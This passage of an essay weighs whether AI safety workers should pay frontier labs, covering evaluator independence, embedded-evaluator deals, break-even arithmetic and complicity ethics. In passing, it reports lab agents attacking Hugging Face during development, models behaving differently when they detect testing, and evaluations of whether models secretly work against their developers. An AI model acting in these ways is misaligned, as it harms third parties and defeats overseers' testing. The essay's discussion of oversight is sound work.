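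Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, as in established industries, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Free research credits outside a contract appear to fall under this last rule, although Apollo does not mention credits.

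Both approaches give the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the lab, since METR could lose tokens that its research relies on and Apollo could lose a paying customer. METR's approach keeps the lab's money out of its staff's salaries. Apollo's relationship with the lab is easier for outsiders to understand, because the lab pays for a defined piece of work. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for evaluators' work and said that the field needed a viable business model.

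The question became more urgent in the autumn of 2026, when both labs began letting evaluators work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests miss what a model does inside the company during development, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They also don't show whether the company's own monitoring works, and a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Ordinary API credits are more limited still, because they cover only released models. Researchers can use them for useful scrutiny of products, but the public can't learn much about how a lab behaves that way.

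On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic also wants them to be financially and operationally independent of it. METR's free tokens are in tension with that independence, though METR also receives tokens from Anthropic's competitors and so does not depend on one lab alone.

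According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and internal tools like those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can demand cuts only in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly if it thinks a cut was unjustified. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Organisations on the middle level see less but can publish without permission, while those on the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

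Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, while the nonprofits in talks with Anthropic about pilots would use their own funds. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, so Accenture is a poor choice by that standard, however good its staff are.

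OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that each will study a particular question using models, training data or other internal material. Apollo, for example, will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports but can't have a finding removed because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it, though it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

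Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement did not meet Altman's promise. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026), published by NPR, also described the pilot as much more restrictive than promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

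Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk. In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to them. OpenAI disputed this account. Even if OpenAI is right, evaluators will learn less if its staff believe the account.

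Before any of these arrangements began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be an effective check on Anthropic. He pointed out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that some of its staff have close social ties to people at the labs. METR itself disclosed those ties and said that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would have to step aside if it followed the rules for accountants who audit companies.

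Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks. As Gyges says, the comparison is weak because Anthropic can send METR home, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. But he goes too far in concluding that METR's presence is no meaningful check. METR has already published unwelcome judgments, for instance that Anthropic's staff survey gave little evidence about risk. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, people would ask why, and a lab that promotes itself as committed to safety would suffer some damage to its reputation.

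Two contributors to an AI safety forum disagreed about a smaller version of the same arrangement, in which a lab gives one outside researcher the same access as an employee. One thought this would protect the researcher from the lab's influence and stop the lab from using her work for its own purposes. The other expected most conflicts of interest to remain, because a large company would still be granting a favour to one person or a small organisation. The evidence from METR and Apollo partly supports both views. Evaluators who are not on a lab's payroll have won publication rights that employees lack, but they had to negotiate those rights with the lab.

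Evaluators also accept limits on what they can say. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information, including details of its funding and relationships with labs, into six levels of confidentiality. In its post about the stolen credits, METR disclosed that it had shown the text to several of the AI companies it works with before publication and made minor changes to the wording. A safety worker with a $1,000 credit has no comparable duties, so in this respect she is freer to criticise the lab than an organisation with much deeper access.

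She can follow the same disclosure practice with little effort. Each paper could include a line stating which lab gave her credits, how much they were worth, and whether anyone there saw the results before publication. METR's example suggests that she should mention ordinary assistance as well as experiments, since a researcher who uses free credits to write code has benefited from the lab too.

### Models that only invited organisations can use

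Safety workers who say they must use the strongest models usually mean the strongest on sale, but in 2026 stronger models sometimes existed. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol as a restricted preview for trusted partners, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which is more powerful than Fable, to a small number of trusted organisations. Axios described a hierarchy that runs from free users, through paying and expert users and people with previews, to insiders who test abilities that no one else can use.

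A subscription gives a safety worker only some of the levels of access in this hierarchy. Free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic don't add to these, because they work only with public models. Anthropic reserves early access for a very limited number of testing partnerships. Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026, American export controls took Fable offline worldwide for nearly three weeks, even for paying users.

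In *Early access for safety testing*, from December 2024, OpenAI invited researchers to apply for access to unreleased models. They were to build new evaluations and demonstrate, under controlled conditions, dangerous abilities that widely used models did not have. The round closed on 10 January 2025. An open call is fairer than relying on contacts, but OpenAI still chose who took part.

Invited evaluators also get versions of models that no customer can buy. According to its records, METR has had access to models without their usual safeguards and to hidden reasoning that labs withhold from the public. Researchers need this kind of access to find out what a model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

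Invited access weakens the argument that safety workers need to buy frontier models. The people who most clearly need the newest models test them before release or examine how the lab trains them, and they get access by invitation, often without paying for the tokens. Everyone else already works without the strongest model. An outside researcher who says her work would be worthless without the best model on sale has to explain why it is still worth doing without access to Mythos.

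A researcher who hopes for an invitation has a reason to avoid annoying the lab that would send it. She may become more cautious without noticing, and outsiders won't be able to tell. The danger is greatest for a lone researcher whose next project depends on one company's early-access list. An evaluator with access to several labs, its own funding and a written right to publish can keep working if one lab withdraws access.

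## Whether good work justifies the purchase

Few safety workers will be invited to test an unreleased model. The rest have to decide whether the work they could do with a public model would do enough good to outweigh the harm of paying for it.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a safety worker costs her organisation $150,000 a year and wants a plan that costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. If her work is worth what it costs, and the plan makes her output 5 percent more valuable than the next-best substitute for the plan would, it adds $7,500 of safety work a year.

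To compare the harm with this, let *h* be the number of dollars of safety work it would take to undo the harm of one dollar of lab revenue. Paying is worse than abstaining if

*h × payment > extra gain,*

which here means that *h* is above 7,500 / 2,400, or about 3.1. Dickens's offset figures are estimates of *h*, with an average of 0.87 and a median of 0.06, so the purchase passes easily on both.

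However, this treats the $2,400 as if it had no other use. If it comes from a safety organisation's budget, or from money the worker would have donated, abstaining also leaves $2,400 for other safety work. Paying is then better only if

*extra gain > (1 + h) × payment.*

The break-even value of *h* falls by exactly one, to about 2.1. The table shows the results of this stricter test for the same worker. The gains are assumptions because no trial has measured what a frontier model adds to safety work over a cheaper one.

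| What she uses | Paid to the lab per year | Extra gain | Gain per dollar paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 plan, 9% gain | $2,400 | $13,500 | 5.6 |
| $200 plan, 5% gain | $2,400 | $7,500 | 3.1 |
| $200 plan, 1% gain | $2,400 | $1,500 | 0.6 |
| $20 plan, 4% gain | $240 | $6,000 | 25 |
| Upgrade from $20 to $200 plan, 1% gain | $2,160 | $1,500 | 0.7 |
| Agents through the API, 20% gain | $50,000 | $30,000 | 0.6 |
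| $1,000 research credit, 2% gain | $0 | $3,000 | No payment |

A purchase passes if the last column is above 1 + *h*, which is 1.06 using Dickens's median and 1.87 using his average. Every purchase that fails produces less than a dollar of safety work per dollar spent, so it would fail even if revenue did no harm.

Whether the $200 plan is worth buying can depend on the alternative. If the $20 plan provides four of the five percentage points, the first $240 a year buys $6,000 of work and the other $2,160 buys only $1,500. A worker who compares the $200 plan with no subscription would buy it, even though the $20 plan is the better purchase.

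The $200 plan pays for itself at a productivity gain of 1.6 percent, and at 3.0 percent it also covers Dickens's average harm. The harm therefore changes the decision only when the gain falls between those two figures. In a 2,000-hour year, they equal 32 and 60 hours, or roughly 40 and 70 minutes a week. Few people could tell whether their own gain is below, within or above that range, judging by how badly the programmers in METR's first trial estimated their own speed. Uncertainty about the gain therefore usually matters more than uncertainty about the harm.

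This changes if *h* is far above Dickens's average. In his model,

*h = extra lab spending per dollar of revenue × safety budget that would offset the labs' harm / total lab spending.*

On Dickens's spending figures, *h* reaches 2.1 only if offsetting the harm would require a safety budget of $100 billion to $400 billion a year. He assumed $0.3 billion to $10 billion.

Dickens suspected that a hundredfold increase in alignment research alone would not be enough, and counted on policy and advocacy as well. Someone who thinks no affordable amount of research will make superintelligence safe in time would set *h* much higher. But if she is an alignment researcher, that belief also implies that her work is worth little, with or without a subscription. An advocate for a halt could hold the same belief and still think her work valuable, so she has to compare the harm from her subscription with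 what her campaign achieves.

The calculation also assumes that safety work does not help the labs, although reinforcement learning from human feedback did. A research credit involves no payment, so by this calculation any gain is enough to justify using the model. The remaining concerns are the lab's influence over the researcher and any paid use that the credit leads to.

### Eating meat to save time

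Critics of AI subscriptions can compare the productivity argument to one an animal advocate could make for eating factory-farmed meat. If a chicken sandwich saves her twenty minutes, and she spends them on a campaign that spares thousands of hens, animals are better off. Many animal advocates would call this a poor excuse, and critics can ask why the argument is any better when a safety worker makes it.

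*Some thoughts on vegetarianism and veganism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to refuse meat even if the benefits of eating it outweigh the harms. The author thinks factory farming is one of the worst atrocities now happening, but that one person's diet matters very little next to their career and donations. Even so, the author takes seriously a rule against participating in atrocities at all. People find ways round a rule that allows exceptions, and they tend to overlook indirect effects, such as making a practice look normal. A shared habit that requires sacrifice can also help members of a movement trust each other.

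All of this could apply to paying labs. A safety worker can reply that the meat eater pays for the thing she objects to, whereas subscribers pay for a model they consider mostly safe and help finance a later one that may not be. That difference is real, but it won't reassure someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, since an uncertain harm to billions of people may be worse than a certain harm to a few chickens.

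The size of the sacrifice matters too. Most people can find a decent lunch without meat. But one former vegan, in another discussion of the same question, estimated that hunger and low energy from the diet had reduced his productivity by as much as 30 percent. If he was right, he is in a similar position to a programmer who would lose her AI agent, and it is less obvious that he should give up meat.

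Testing a frontier model is more like taking a job on a factory farm to film it. The investigator does some of the farm's work, but few animal advocates would object, because she could not get the footage any other way.

### Complicity in what the labs do

Even a worker whose purchase passes the break-even test may deserve some blame. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, tried to work out how much blame people deserve for contributing to others' wrongs. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, applied Lepora and Goodin's theory to fertility clinics that promote unproven treatments. On this account, a doctor at such a clinic is complicit if she contributes voluntarily and knows, or should know, both that she is contributing and that the practice is wrong, even if she doesn't share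 the clinic's aims.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives their measure of blame as a formula:

*blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).*

Responsibility covers how freely someone acts and how much she knows. Badness is how wrong the main wrongdoer's conduct is. Safety workers disagree about whether the labs are doing anything wrong, and if the labs aren't, their customers have no wrong to contribute to. Contribution covers, among other things, how essential someone's part is and how close it is to the harm.

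These factors have no natural units, so the numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose a safety worker pays freely, knows what the money does and thinks the wrong is grave, so that responsibility and badness are both 1. If her contribution is 0.001 and she does not share the lab's purpose, her blame is 0.001. Now suppose she also hopes the lab will win the race because she wants a better assistant next year, and this counts as a shared purpose of 0.1. Her blame rises to 0.101, about a hundred times as much.

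The formula therefore makes purpose matter far more than money for very small contributors. This seems partly right. For example, Adam Shriver, a vegan philosopher, has advocated editing farm animals' genes so that they suffer less pain. *Genome Editing in Livestock, Complicity, and the Technological Fix Objection* holds that he is less culpable for supporting factory farming than scientists who edit animals to produce more meat because they want the farms to prosper. But the formula also leaves badness out of the second term, so sharing the purpose of a petty theft would count as much as sharing the purpose of a massacre.

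On Lepora and Goodin's account, safety workers' knowledge makes them more to blame for buying frontier AI. A customer who has never heard that AI might be catastrophic bears little responsibility for funding it, but an alignment researcher who spends the same 20 dollars may have written papers on the subject.

Two common excuses are also weaker here than in the calculation. One is that another customer would take her place. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper on services for drug users, gives the example of someone who sells a gun to a murderer and is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere. The other is that her payment is too small to matter. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues that people who knowingly participate in a collective harm are blameworthy even if they make no causal difference to it. If so, she isn't excused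 by the fact that all safety workers' subscriptions together come to half an hour of Anthropic's revenue. She could still deny that buying a product counts as participating, as working for the lab or investing in it would.

None of this proves that she shouldn't pay. Stanbury and colleagues argue that complicity always makes someone blameworthy to some extent, but that whether she is blameworthy all things considered depends on how she responds. She could challenge what the lab does, reduce her own part in it, or declare and justify that part while raising her concerns. For a subscriber, this might mean choosing a smaller plan, saying publicly what she uses it for and supporting laws that would bind the lab. Some subscribers also donate, though it would be better still to donate and not do the harm. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Ladish (2023) describes giving $480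 to match two years of payments.

Contributing to wrongdoing may also be right overall if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, according to the publisher's description of the paperback of Lepora and Goodin (2015). An aid worker who supplies a warlord in order to feed starving people may be choosing the lesser evil, though Lepora and Goodin would still call it an evil. The "only way" condition is stricter than breaking even, and a researcher who would work 5 percent more slowly with an open-weight model does not meet it, because they have another way to do the same good.

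### Exemptions, integrity and enjoyment

One commenter on the vegetarianism essay imagined a medieval king who kicks people who get in his way. When a servant objects, the king replies that his good work is so important that the kicks are a rounding error. He may be right about the size of the harm, but his excuse is that he matters more than other people, and the kicks do nothing for his work. Another commenter pointed out that not kicking people saves time, whereas avoiding animal products can take a lot of it. A safety worker can similarly argue that giving up a programming agent would take time away from their work. One who uses the most expensive plan to write birthday poems has a weaker case because the poems, like the kicks, don't help the work.

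The calculation would also justify subscriptions for far more people than safety workers. Suppose an accountant who earns $80,000 a year gets 2 percent more done with a $20-a-month plan, gaining $1,600 for $240. On Dickens's average, $209 of safety work would undo the harm. If a gain like this justifies subscribing, almost no professional has a reason to boycott the labs. A safety worker could accept that conclusion, but she can't consistently rely on this arithmetic for herself and tell the accountant to cancel unless her case differs in some other way, for example because her work reduces the danger that motivates the boycott.

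How much her exemption weakens a boycott depends partly on the boycott's target. The historian Rutger Bregman, quoted in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, argued that successful boycotts pick a single target that is symbolically powerful and vulnerable. A critic there replied that Bregman gave only one example, the Montgomery bus boycott, and no evidence that it was an important cause of the end of segregation. If Bregman is right that a boycott should have a single target, such as ChatGPT, most safety workers wouldn't need an exemption, because they could switch to Claude. Many more would need one under a boycott of all generative AI, like the one Marcus wants.

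Outsiders would find an exemption easier to accept if they could check it. A researcher could name the project, say which cheaper models she tried and why they failed, and cancel when the project ends. Few people who claim their work requires a frontier model do these things.

Integrity is a separate concern, about how paying affects the person who pays. A commenter on the vegetarianism essay said he began to see animals as morally important only after he stopped eating them. He suspected that eating meat distorts people's judgement, though he admitted that the papers supporting this were probably poor. A safety worker who depends on Claude every day might similarly become reluctant to believe that Anthropic is dangerous. The essay's author was less sure that sacrifice makes people better. Some people feel they have done their share and do less afterwards, and others come to resent the constraint.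 There are also so many wrongs in the world that anyone who tried to avoid taking part in all of them would have little time for anything else.

A safety worker who subscribes just because she likes the tool could admit it. In *Confessions of a Cheeseburger Ethicist*, a philosopher accepts that he ought to be vegan and says that most purchases of animal products have no adequate justification. He doesn't claim that his work requires them. A safety worker who likewise admitted that her subscription lacked adequate justification would have a weaker excuse than one whose experiments need it, but she wouldn't weaken the standard for everyone else.

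Such candour is useful because people judge badly whether their work requires something they enjoy. Seth Wynes and his colleagues tested a claim of this kind in *Academic air travel has a limited influence on professional success*, using travel data from their own university. According to Chemistry World, they found no significant relationship between academics' emissions from flying and their research productivity, although people with higher salaries flew more. According to Wynes's summary in Marginal Revolution's *Flying and academic quality* (2019), academics in subjects such as climate change flew as much as their peers and took as many easily avoidable trips. Data from one university cannot show that any particular flight was useless, but academics who knew the harm well evidently took trips their work did not require.

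Defenders of paying for AI can still appeal to the climate researcher who flies for work but not for pleasure. The Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute, has a policy based on a similar idea. According to Stay Grounded's *Tyndall Centre for Climate Change Research*, its staff commit to setting personal emissions targets and using a decision tree to justify trips. They also fill in a short monthly survey and get feedback on it every three months. Climate Home News reported that the people who wrote the policy accept that one scientist's emissions have a negligible effect on the climate, but think it critical that people see scientists' actions as consistent with their message.

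A rule that allows use for work but not for pleasure makes less sense for a flat monthly plan than for flights. Every holiday flight burns fuel, but once a safety worker has paid $200 for the month, using the model to plan a holiday sends the lab no more money and may cost it some. The rule should therefore apply to the purchase, so that she buys only the plan her work justifies and cancels it when that work ends. On an API bill, where she pays for each use, separating work from pleasure would make sense, as it does for flights.

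### Four safety workers

A strict rule against paying labs would rule out buying access to frontier AI for an interpretability researcher, an evaluator, a policy adviser and a protest organiser. The break-even test would support buying it for all four, if each makes a sensible purchase. People who also care whether the purchase is necessary, what it is for, or how it looks to others would give the four different answers. In the illustrative figures below, the first three each cost their organisations $150,000 a year, and the organiser costs $60,000.

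| Person | Purchase | Extra gain | Gain per dollar paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher | $200 plan for programming, $2,400 a year | 3.6%, or $5,400 | 2.3 |
| Evaluator of new models | API use, $10,000 a year | $30,000 | 3.0 |
| Policy adviser | Three months of a $20 plan, $60 a year | 0.5%, or $750 | 12.5 |
| Protest organiser | $20 plan, $240 a year | 3%, or $1,800 | 7.5 |

The interpretability researcher studies open-weight models, so she wants the paid model only as a programming tool. Programming takes 40 percent of her time. An open-weight agent would make it 2.5 times as fast and the paid agent 3 times as fast, so she would get 3.6 percent more done with the paid one. If half of that gain comes from tasks of little value, the last column falls to about 1.1. The plan then passes with Dickens's median estimate of harm but fails with his average, and she is the only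 person in the table whose decision depends on which of the two is used. She also fails Lepora and Goodin's condition, because she can do the same research with an open-weight agent and finish slightly later. She could settle much of this by working with an open-weight agent for a month, since she has the skills to set it up.

The evaluator's position is almost the reverse. She spends half the year testing a new closed model, work worth $75,000. Without access she would test an open-weight model instead, which is worth $45,000, so access adds $30,000. Nobody can find out what a particular new model does by testing another one, so she meets the "only way" condition if the findings matter enough. A strict rule against paying would hurt her more than the others, because she would have to drop the project or rely on a grant from the lab, which would raise problems of independence. Her research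 doesn't justify buying a separate chat plan that she uses for email. A favourable result could also help the lab sell its model, so she reduces her part in the harm only if she is free to publish unfavourable ones.

For the policy adviser, the size of the purchase matters most. To learn what current models can do, she could buy three separate months of the cheapest plan for $60 a year. Even using Dickens's figure for average harm, she needs to gain only $112 of work, about an hour and a half of her time, to justify this. A year of the $200-a-month plan would require a gain of 60 hours. Someone who thinks the purchase must be necessary might object even to the $60, since she could watch a colleague use a model and read published evaluations. But someone who cares more about purpose and contribution would find little to blame, provided she tells officials that she has used the tools she is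 advising them about.

The arithmetic favours the protest organiser more than the researcher or the evaluator, but her purchase is the hardest to defend. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* lets members use AI for research and for developing ideas, but tells them not to publish AI-generated content as their own, because critics could easily call them hypocrites. The policy covers what an audience might see and does not mention paying the labs. If news of her subscription set the campaign back by more than 3 percent of the value of her work, the loss would exceed her gain from using AI, even if the revenue did no harm. The climate studies suggest that such a loss is plausible for someone who acts against her own advice.

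Whether she can justify the subscription therefore depends on what she asks of other people. As with the campaign groups, she can defend it if she wants a law that limits what labs build, but hardly at all if she asks the public to cancel their subscriptions. A free plan would not help her much then, because she would still be using the product she asks others to abandon. An open-weight model would be consistent with a boycott of the labs, but she would have to keep explaining the difference at protests.
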